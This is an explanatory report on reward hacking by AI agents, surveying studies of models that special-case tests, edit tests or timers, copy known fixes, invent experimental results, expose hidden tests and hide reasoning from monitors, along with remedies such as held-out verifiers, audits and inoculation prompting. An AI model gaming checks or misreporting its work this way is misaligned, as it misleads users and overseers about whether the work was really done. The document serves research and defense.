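An agent can *special-case the tests* by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. In an elaborate example from *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to build a compiler, which translates programs in the language C into instructions a computer can run. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up each program in the table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

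An agent can also *alter the measurement*. When METR asked OpenAI's o3 to speed up a program for graphics chips, o3 eventually tampered with the timer, which let it set the recorded time to any value. Other agents have edited the tests, or returned an object that counts as equal to anything a test compares it with.

*Looking up the answer* is possible because many coding benchmarks use bugs that real projects have already fixed. The fix is on the web, and sometimes also in the project's history on the agent's disk. The AI CUDA Engineer did something similar when it read the answer from the computer's memory.

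Finally, an agent can *exploit numerical tolerance* by staying within the margin of error a verifier allows. METR asked o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model without changing what the script does. After a few failures, o1-preview skipped the training, copied the reference model and added random noise to make the copy look trained.

### How many agents look up the fix?

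In June 2026, Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, used a model to review the records of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro tasks (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*). The model wasn't shown which attempts had passed. It classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Opus found the fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word in 57% of all attempts, and found it in the project's history in 9%.

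Cursor then removed the history and blocked most internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of Opus's original 87 points, but its score fell by only 14 points, so it could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without looking anything up. This rough estimate suggests that agents often look up answers because it is easier, even when they could do the work.

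Blocking access also changed how the models ranked. Cursor compared 18 combinations of model and effort level on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual. Composer 2.5 fell from ninth with open access to last without it. Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest effort level lost only 0.3 points and rose from fifteenth to eighth.

An agent that looks up the fix for a bug in a benchmark is cheating by NIST's definition, because the benchmark's designers wanted to know whether the agent could fix the bug itself. In one case, an agent couldn't reproduce a bug from 2019 because the software on its machine was newer than the fix. It inferred that someone had solved the problem and went looking for the solution. Looking up a fix isn't necessarily dishonest, since a programmer who discovered that a project had already fixed a bug would be right to copy the fix.

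Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, use a stricter definition. They work at Scale AI, a company that builds benchmarks, and had language models judge 3,810 passing runs on five of them. A run counted as a violation only if there was direct evidence that the agent had used an exploit, had done so knowingly, and had affected or tried to affect its grade. These are the shares of passed SWE-Bench Pro tasks with at least one violation:

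| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Most of the drop in the newest models' violation rate came from fewer searches of project histories. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the drop to better alignment, because they used existing runs, and the newer models may have had less access to the histories or the internet. Little of the drop is explained by Fable 5.1 passing 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, which had violations on 12 of those. A model that stops cheating on a task it can't solve will fail it, and failed tasks are left out of the comparison. But on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5's violation rate was still 67%.

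The rates were much lower on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line. GPT-5.6 Sol had violations on 13% of the tasks it passed, and Fable 5 on 1.5%. The very high rates on SWE-Bench Pro therefore depend on how easily agents could find the answers there.

Two of the researchers checked the method by labelling 39 runs themselves. They disagreed on five of the runs about whether the agent had earned its pass. The models' labels matched theirs in all 31 runs where the two researchers fully agreed, but that is a small sample for a study of thousands of runs.

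OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Cursor's results suggest that looking up fixes contributed to the rise, but Opus 4.8 still scored 73.0% without access to those fixes, about three times the starting rate.

### How often do weak tests let wrong programs through?

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found incorrect code changes that passed all the tests for 28.5% of 49 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified. Across 134 submissions to the benchmark, models scored about 14 points higher on tasks with such weak tests than on other tasks of similar difficulty. This doesn't prove that the models were gaming the tests, because honest mistakes can also pass weak tests.

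Tests can also miss hacks in programs that give correct outputs. GSO is a benchmark in which agents try to make real software faster. Shetty and Jain (2025), who run it, found that up to 30% of a model's attempts were hacks that the correctness tests did not catch.

Zhao and colleagues measured the problem in much larger programs. They gave agents 30 tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system core of about 110,000 lines. The agents could see the tests that checked each feature on its own, but not the tests that combined features. The *reward hacking gap* is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

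A database that one agent built passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for each type of query, and the pieces couldn't share information when a query combined several types. Zhao and colleagues don't consider this deliberate, and they found deliberate exploits rare. The gap they measure between visible and hidden test scores therefore includes a lot of ordinary bad engineering.

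The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, though, so some short tasks also had large gaps.

Search can make this worse, as it did with the fake compiler. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the version with the best visible score, which was the lookup table. A developer who saw only the visible tests would have made the same choice.

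### What agents do when honest work can't pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the instructions. For example, a test might require 5 from a function that should return 4. They told the agents to follow the instructions and not to modify the tests, so any pass was cheating and they did not have to judge the agents' intent.

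OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks where one expected value in the tests was wrong, and on 54% of those where two tests contradicted each other. On LiveCodeBench, which has short, self-contained programming problems, it cheated on only 2.9% of the tasks with one wrong expected value. When Claude models cheated, they mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also used subtler methods, such as writing a function that counts how often a test has called it and changes its answer based on the count.

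Something similar happens by accident when a benchmark has faulty tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench and let them see and edit most of the tests. Nine problems were ambiguous, often because the tests accepted only one of several valid answers. The study counted hard-coded answers and tampering with the tests as hacks, and people reviewed the suspicious cases.

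| Agent | Hard-coded answers, 145 clear problems | Hard-coded answers, 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0 | 2 |

Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote "heuristic" solutions to 21% of the clear problems, such as programs that searched small cases properly and returned a fixed guess for large ones. Gabor and colleagues did not count these as reward hacking, but counting them would have made Claude's reward hacking rate on clear problems about ten times as high.

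In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) studied the opposite situation, in which agents could do the work honestly but could also take shortcuts. In one task, which required searching a large log for certain records, an o3 agent copied the answers from a file it found in a neighbouring folder. Thaman counted any such shortcut, even when the final answer was correct. Across 13 models, the shortcut rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

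He also made harder versions of the tasks, which had the same shortcuts but took about twice as many steps to complete honestly. The shortcut rate rose for all 13 models. For o3 it rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0% to 1.8%, though the second increase is too small to be reliable by itself.

METR's figures also vary widely between sets of tasks. According to Luo and colleagues, METR found in June 2025 that o3 hacked in 30.4% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in 0.7% on HCAST, a broader set. One possible reason is that agents could see the scoring code in RE-Bench. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which Rogero summarises, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. That figure includes failed attempts, so it isn't comparable with Cursor's 63%, which is a share of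 successes.

### Do more capable models hack more?

The studies disagree, partly because they count different things:

| Study | What counts as a hack | Pattern across models |
|---|---|---|
| Jain | Retrieving the known fix | More common in newer Claude models, with less of an increase in GPT models |
| Zhong and colleagues | Passing a test that contradicts the instructions | Generally higher in stronger models, but lower in newer Claude models |
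| Luo and colleagues | A deliberate exploit aimed at the grade | Rose over several releases, then fell sharply |
| Zhao and colleagues | Passing visible tests but failing hidden ones | Lower in stronger models |
| Gabor and colleagues | Hard-coding answers or tampering with tests | No clear trend over time |

A model's hacking rate depends on how often it can do the task without cheating, how good it is at finding exploits, and how likely it is to use them. A more capable model is better at both doing the task and finding exploits, so greater capability can raise or lower the rate.

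The studies disagree partly because their tasks and measures differ. Zhong and colleagues' tasks have no honest solution, so being stronger can only help a model find an exploit. The gap Zhao and colleagues measure includes honest bugs, which weaker models write more often. Gabor and colleagues used a fixed set of problems, which get easier for each new model. They point out that the hacking may have moved to harder tasks rather than decreased.

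Models of similar ability can take shortcuts at very different rates. In Thaman's tests, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 both completed about 88% of the tasks, but o3 took shortcuts in 11.8% of runs and Opus in none. Thaman also compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, trained mainly on example answers, took shortcuts in 0.6% of runs, compared with 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning. This would be expected if training had rewarded errors that the verifier accepted, although the two models' training also differed in other ways.

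EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* more directly separates models' ability to exploit tests from their tendency to do so unprompted. The researchers trained models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 new kinds. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that request, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in under 5%.

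More capable models use more elaborate exploits. Rogero describes how Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the encrypted answers online and tried to decode them. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol exposed a task's secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. Sol also cheated more often than any other public model on METR's set of software tasks, and METR did not consider the results a robust measure of Sol's ability.

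### Does it help to tell a model not to cheat?

Telling models not to cheat has had little effect. Rogero reproduces a test from 2025 in which METR added different requests to the same task. With the original instructions, the model hacked in 80% of attempts. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and "Please do not reward hack" lowered it to 70%. Asking the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended raised the rate to 95%. All the figures are multiples of five, which suggests about 20 attempts with each prompt, so these differences may be noise.

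Zhong and colleagues reduced cheating much more with detailed instructions. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt only told them to implement the specification and not to modify the tests. With the strictest prompt, which also told them to look for faulty tests and to stop and explain if they found any, GPT-5's rate fell from as high as 92% to 1%, and o3's fell to 33%.

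This prompt probably worked so well because it gave the models something else to do when they got stuck. But it also described the problem the researchers had planted, which a developer usually wouldn't know about. Stricter wording helped much less on the larger SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

Letting the agents end an attempt by asking for a person to intervene helped more on those tasks. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. By contrast, Jain found that agents tried to hack more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

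### AI systems that run whole studies

An AI system that runs a whole machine-learning study has even more opportunities to game its verifier, because it may in effect write part of that verifier by choosing the data, the measure of success and which results to report.

One danger is *test-set leakage*, in which information about the test data gets into training. The model then scores well without having learned anything general. A related problem arises when the training and test data share a quirk. Rogero cites a 2018 study in which human researchers, with no intention of cheating, trained models to detect pneumonia in chest scans. The models partly learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common, and did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals.

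*Selective reporting* can be just as misleading. Suppose a system tries 20 versions of a method, all of them truly 80% accurate, and scores each on 1,000 test examples. Chance alone makes the scores vary, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 1000} \approx 1.3 \text{ percentage points}.$$

If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will be about 2.4 points too high on average. The system could report an improvement to 82.4% when there was none, without falsifying any number in the paper. This would show up if the winner were tested once on data the system had not used to choose it.

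A system can also pick a *convenient metric*, such as overall accuracy in diagnosing a disease that only 1% of patients have. A model that always answers "healthy" is then 99% accurate.

Some agents have gone further and made up results. One of Thaman's tasks was a small machine-learning study in which the agent had to prepare data, train a model and evaluate it. The checker required a model file and a report with three performance figures. A DeepSeek-R1-Zero agent read the checker's code and saw that it never loaded the model. The agent invented plausible figures and submitted them with an empty model file, and the submission passed. In its reasoning, the agent described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

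Thaman caught this only because he evaluated the model again on hidden data. He also found that shortcuts became much more common when tasks had at least five steps. The fifth step was the first that the agent couldn't check itself, such as evaluation on data it had never seen. Many research projects include a similar step, and an agent may be most likely to invent a result there.

A reader of the finished paper would struggle to notice any of this, as did the auditors in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* who saw only the manuscript. If a paper omits the failed runs, nothing in it shows that the reporting was selective.

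These examples show that such failures happen, but not how often. Most published measurements come from coding tasks, where hidden tests or a known fix make hacks much easier to identify.

### Is checking becoming the bottleneck?

According to Rogero's summary, *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by Alibaba's Qwen Team, argues that hacking becomes more common as coding agents get too good for verifiers to check their work reliably. The team found that penalising known patterns of hacking during training reduces hacking but doesn't eliminate it. In earlier work, the team blocked agents from using certain GitHub commands to find answers, and the agents tried to get the same information with other commands.

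Studies of how well models detect cheating partly support the Qwen Team. Gabor and colleagues found that model judges were very good at spotting hacks in short programs, and two of the seven judges made no mistakes on the clear problems. Zhong and colleagues' judges caught 86–89% of the cheating on short problems, but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks, where the changes can involve several files. If this pattern continues, judges will miss even more cheating in programs with tens of thousands of lines, where Zhao and colleagues found the largest gaps.

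Checking is less of a bottleneck when the developer can remove the opportunity to cheat. Cursor stopped Opus 4.8 from looking up fixes by removing the history and restricting the network, without needing to understand the code it wrote. This works for known shortcuts, but it can't show whether a new database will handle untested queries.

In everyday use there is often no hidden test, and the user has to rely on the agent's own account of what it did. Rogero cites a 2026 study in which Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, searched real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Transluce found a severe case in nearly 2% of the sessions.

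## What makes a verifier harder to game, and what does it cost?

A developer who can't rely on an agent's own account of its work has to get better evidence elsewhere. Most ways of making a verifier harder to game take more time or money, or are less convenient. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, compared about 150 verifiers for robots, ranging from people who watch the robot to signals from the robot's own model. The cheaper, earlier and more frequent a verifier's verdicts were, the less reliably a high score indicated that the robot had done its task. This pattern comes from classifying published systems, not from an experiment. A proof kernel is an exception because it is both cheap and reliable at its narrow job.

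### Keeping the grader out of reach

The most basic remedy is to run the verifier on a separate machine after the agent has finished, with tests the agent could never read or edit. This prevents the agent from rewriting the tests, tampering with the timer or returning an answer left in memory. A program that handles only the examples in the instructions can still pass unless the hidden tests cover other cases.

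If an agent can't get the answers one way, it may try another. Rogero describes agents in 2026 that went from searching GitHub for the answers to attacking Hugging Face as easier routes failed. A developer therefore has to secure the network and any internal services the agent can reach, as well as the test files.

Running the tests elsewhere takes little effort. Cutting off the internet has a bigger downside because it makes the agent's job slightly different from that of programmers, who normally download packages and read documentation. Hiding the tests also makes vague instructions more harmful. If a test requires a detail that the instructions never mention, an honest agent has no way to find out, and the verifier rejects working code. A person has to fix the instructions before the tests are hidden.

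### Verifiers that training never touches

A *held-out verifier* is one that developers never use for training and apply only to the final results. It catches exploits that work only on the training verifier. For example, when Helff and colleagues renamed the trains, the lists of labels stopped working. It misses any error that both verifiers share. Two language models trained on similar text probably share many errors, so the held-out verifier should, if possible, be a different kind of checker, such as a person or, for formal proofs, an independent kernel.

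Held-out verifiers also wear out. Suppose training always produces a model that hacks, and the held-out verifier fails to notice this in 5% of models. A developer who trains one model and tests it has a 5% chance of being fooled. A developer who keeps retraining until a model passes, for up to 20 attempts, has a chance of

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

No model has trained on the held-out verifier's verdicts, but the developer has used them to choose among models. To avoid this, the developer has to limit how often anyone uses the verifier to make decisions, and replace it from time to time.

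Publishing solutions can also make a test less useful. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is a set of 68 Erdős problems for which an AI system must write a complete proof or disproof in Lean. OpenAI's October release solved many of them at once. Epoch AI generally avoids linking to solutions, partly because later models may train on them. Lean's kernel could still check whether a later model's proof was correct, but that check wouldn't show whether the model had worked out the proof or reproduced it from training data.

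### How many results does an audit need to check?

Checking a random sample is much cheaper than checking everything. If a share $p$ of the results is wrong, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen results are all correct is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If an auditor checks 60 results and finds no errors, the error rate is below about 5% with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 results with no errors. One error among the 60 raises the limit from 4.9% to 7.7%.

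OpenAI's October release is an obvious candidate for such an audit, because about 420 of its manuscripts had no formal proof of their top-line results. In a batch that small, the auditor reads a sizeable fraction of all the papers, so the limits are tighter than the general formula gives:

| Papers audited, all correct | Highest error rate, very large collection | Most wrong papers among 420 |
|---|---|---|
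| 60 | 4.9% | 18 (4.3%) |
| 189 | 1.6% | 4 (1.0%) |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2 (0.5%) |

First Proof's graders got through about 20 answers a day, so a similar panel would need at least three days to check OpenAI's 60 papers, many of which are much longer than those answers. If each paper took one expert a week, the audit would take 60 expert-weeks, or a little over a year of one person's time. Sixty experts working in parallel could have finished in a week. The audit would probably cost more than generating the papers did, but that is a small expense for OpenAI.

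The arithmetic holds only if the auditor never misses an error. If the auditor notices only half of them, a clean sample of 60 puts an upper bound of about 10% on the error rate instead of 5%. The audit gives no information about any kind of error the auditor never notices, however large the sample. Using a language model as the auditor would cost less but make both problems worse.

The sample must also be random. Readers tend to start with famous results or their own specialty, and a company might prefer to submit the papers it trusts most. Someone outside the company should draw the sample from a fixed list of papers. A clean result then applies to the list as a whole, even if one mistake affected several papers on it, but it doesn't apply to the next model's papers.

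An audit like this would give a good estimate of a release's overall error rate, but it could easily miss an error in any particular paper. Even if a sample of 60 papers contained no errors, as many as 18 of the 420 papers could still be wrong, and a famous proof could depend on one of them. Headline results and the papers they rely on therefore need individual checks.

Moya and colleagues proved that the training record lacks information about correctness, which random audits during training supply. Random audits catch common exploits quickly. If an exploit accounts for 10% of accepted outputs, 29 audits have a 95% chance of including at least one example. An exploit that accounts for 0.1% requires about 3,000 audits for the same chance.

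### Telling a model that it may cheat

No one can find every exploit before training begins, so some developers also try to limit what a model learns from the exploits it finds. In *inoculation prompting*, as Anthropic describes it, developers change the training prompts to explicitly request the unwanted behaviour and use ordinary prompts afterwards.

The reason to do this is that learned cheating can spread to other behaviour. In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with exploitable tests, and gave the models hints about the exploits. According to Rogero, the models that learned to hack became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. When the training prompt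 presented hacking as acceptable, the models still hacked but mostly didn't develop the other misbehaviour.

One possible explanation is that a model rewarded for forbidden cheating becomes more like an assistant that misbehaves in general, while a model whose prompt allows cheating is only following instructions. Rogero notes that the reason inoculation works is still poorly understood.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, which the model could pass by hard-coding the expected outputs or by exiting before the tests ran. By the end of training, the models that had learned to hack the tests did so nearly 100% of the time. The researchers then measured misbehaviour in several ways, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system and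 whether it would frame a colleague for a legal violation. The five runs that had learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined scale where higher is worse. Models whose prompt included "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" also hacked, but they scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

Jose and Stastny then tried to inoculate a model in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then described hacking favorably, even when challenged, so a developer who had only asked about its views would have expected the inoculation to work. But after the model learned to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the models with no inoculation.

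Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that misbehaviour can return after inoculation prompting when a later prompt resembles the training prompt. They trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for such answers. The model behaved well without the prompt, but when they restored it, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions. It did so about 22% of the time if it had trained on another model's answers, and about 12% if it had trained on its own.

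In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, even an instruction with the opposite meaning triggered the unwanted behaviour. The problem was smaller in their tests when models were trained on their own outputs or reasoned before answering. Anthropic's models did both during reinforcement learning, so the gap may be smaller there than in these experiments, but it probably isn't zero.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, raise a related doubt about the evidence. A model can learn to show a trait only when it sees the training prompt, so removing *any* fixed prompt may make the trait, good or bad, seem to disappear. They found that rewording the inoculation prompt during training reduces this effect.

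This can't explain all of the benefit. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that inoculation prompts worked better than placebo prompts on three small models. Strong inoculation cut misaligned behaviour from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%. But Jose and Stastny mention another replication of Anthropic's study, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit.

The wording of an inoculation prompt can matter too. Mallen, who worked on an earlier study of the technique, notes that specific prompts worked best when models learned from fixed examples, but that writing one requires knowing how the model will cheat. General prompts seem to work in reinforcement learning. Suppressing a bad habit also doesn't teach the model what to do instead. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely learned to correct a user's false claim.

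Inoculation prompting only adds a sentence or two to the training prompt, though it can make a model learn to hack sooner. It seems worth using to limit the damage from hacking. But it doesn't make the verifier more accurate, so a research system trained this way could still submit wrong results that pass.

Rogero reports that penalising the hacks a monitor detects in a model's written reasoning can teach the model to hide its reasoning and keep hacking.

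### What mathematicians want from AI companies

Mathematicians can decide what counts as a properly published result, even though they can't change how companies train their models. A working group of 16 people released the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) on 2 June, after a conference in Leiden the previous September. It arose from worries about plausible but wrong proofs, missing credit and publicity before anyone has checked the work.

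The drafters want authors to disclose their tools and computing resources, search properly for earlier work, and provide formal proofs where feasible. Human authors should remain responsible for correctness. The drafters want professional organisations to consider requiring human explanations of the central arguments in AI-generated proofs, or outside review before submission. They also want these organisations to insist on peer-reviewed publication, with press releases and blog posts only as supplements. Publishers and companies, they say, should get authors' consent before using their work as training data.

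The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and the European Mathematical Society called it timely and important. It has at least 2,616 signatories. One of them is the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, according to The Next Web's *The world’s mathematicians just issued a formal declaration*.

Resistance comes from two directions. OpenAI still published its October papers before any peer review. The Association for Human Mathematics goes further than the declaration by calling for an end to work with OpenAI. The declaration allows collaboration with companies that meet its standards.

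The declaration's demands would catch many problems that a proof kernel misses, such as missing citations and unreadable arguments. They would also cause delays, often of half a year or more. That is a lot to ask for a result that Lean has checked, but much more reasonable for one that it hasn't. The drafters also have no way to enforce their standards on companies, and admit that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions. Journals and funders could enforce some of these standards, but a company that mainly wants publicity can announce its results without a journal.

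The Erdős problems site, which Kevin Weil misread in 2025, is a smaller example. Because its "open" label doesn't rule out a published solution, anyone with an AI-generated proof should search the literature again before calling it new. The site's maintainer, Thomas Bloom, said in December 2025 that he had no plans to add AI features and did not use AI to collect or transcribe the problems. Avoiding AI keeps AI-written mistakes out of the problem statements, but it makes the site depend on how much time its human contributors have.

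Bloom also chose the 68 problems for Epoch AI's test. Because the Lean statements exist before a system attempts the problems, the system can't prove an easier statement instead. People still have to check the statements, but only once for all systems.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Auditors of AI-generated research do much better when they can see both the finished paper and records of how the system worked. Companies hold those records, and in 2026 some began giving outside evaluators access.

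Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

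In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence. It also listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can tell where they have to trust METR's reasoning without being able to check it.

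In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This published disagreement with the company is some evidence that the evaluators are independent.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the acceleration assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. A larger arrangement could cost far more. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five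 years. Anthropic also acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

*Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes similar agreements that OpenAI reached in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

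These evaluators mainly assess the risks of models and the companies' safety practices. Nobody has announced plans for them to check mathematical papers. But people with this access could draw a random sample from a release and find out how many attempts failed and what the model had read before it produced a proof. Little of that information would help a competitor, so companies would have less reason to redact it.

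### Should AI training work more like a legal system?

In August 2026 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that developers should treat reward hacking as a problem of institutional design. He notes that a model that hacks its reward is doing what training selects for. Developers can patch each exploit, but the models get better at finding new ones, and nobody can list in advance every result that people would reject. He therefore doubts that any fixed verifier can resist gaming forever.

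He also thinks current training is much worse than it has to be. In the Hugging Face incident, some of the files the agents needed were missing, so they had no honest way to finish. They couldn't report this, the verifier didn't detect the problem, and hardly anyone was monitoring them. People already knew that attacking another company was wrong, but that knowledge wasn't built into the reward.

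Millidge proposes a court-like system in which an agent can appeal if a task is impossible or the verifier is faulty. The appeal must include evidence that is easy to check, such as a list of the missing files. When the agent finishes a task, it separately reports any cheating. The verifier keeps a record of past hacks and writes new tests. A stronger verifier settles disagreements, people decide the hardest cases, and random audits include cases where everyone agrees.

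The agent must also estimate the probability $r$ that its appeal will succeed. Training then penalises it by

$$(r - o)^2,$$

where $o$ is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. This is the *Brier score*, and an agent minimises its average penalty by giving its honest estimate. If an appeal has a 30% chance, claiming 30% costs 0.21 on average, while claiming 90% costs 0.57. An agent therefore gains nothing by exaggerating weak complaints.

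Parts of Millidge's proposal have some support. Some models cheated much less in Zhong and colleagues' tests when they could stop and ask for a person, and DeepSeek rewarded its proof-writing model for admitting flaws. But Millidge calls the proposal speculative, and nobody seems to have tested the whole system. The system would need more computing and human time, and the top-level verifier could still be wrong. The agent and the verifier could also develop the same blind spot.

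Another weakness of the comparison with human institutions is that courts and journals work partly because people care about their reputations, expect to deal with each other again, and fear punishment. A researcher who fakes one result can lose a career, but a model in training has no career at stake and usually starts each task with no memory of the last one.

Punishment does have an equivalent in training, because a penalty makes the penalised behaviour less frequent whether or not the model fears anything. Suppose a hack always passes the verifier and earns 1, but an auditor checks a random share $a$ of accepted results and gives each hack it finds a penalty of $P$ instead. Honest work succeeds with probability $s$ and also earns 1. Honest work then earns more on average if

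$$s > 1 - a(1+P).$$

If honest work succeeds 30% of the time and the auditor checks 10% of results, the penalty must be more than 6. This fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that a model ignored an exploit when it earned less than solving the task. But the formula assumes that the auditor recognises every hack it checks. If some hacks fool the auditor, the penalty will push the model towards those.

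Reputation and repeated dealings apply much better to the company that owns the model than to the model itself. After the embarrassment of October 2025, OpenAI was more careful with its next famous result, and it will want mathematicians to believe its future papers. But a company that designs the verifier, hears the appeals and profits from accepted results is in effect judging its own case. Millidge's separate verifiers don't solve this if they all belong to the same company.

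Outside audits would give a company less reason to tolerate errors, because it would expect more of them to come to light. A random audit of 60 papers from a batch of 420 would find only about one in seven of the batch's errors. But if the auditors published the error rate, it would affect the reputation of the whole batch, including the papers they hadn't read.
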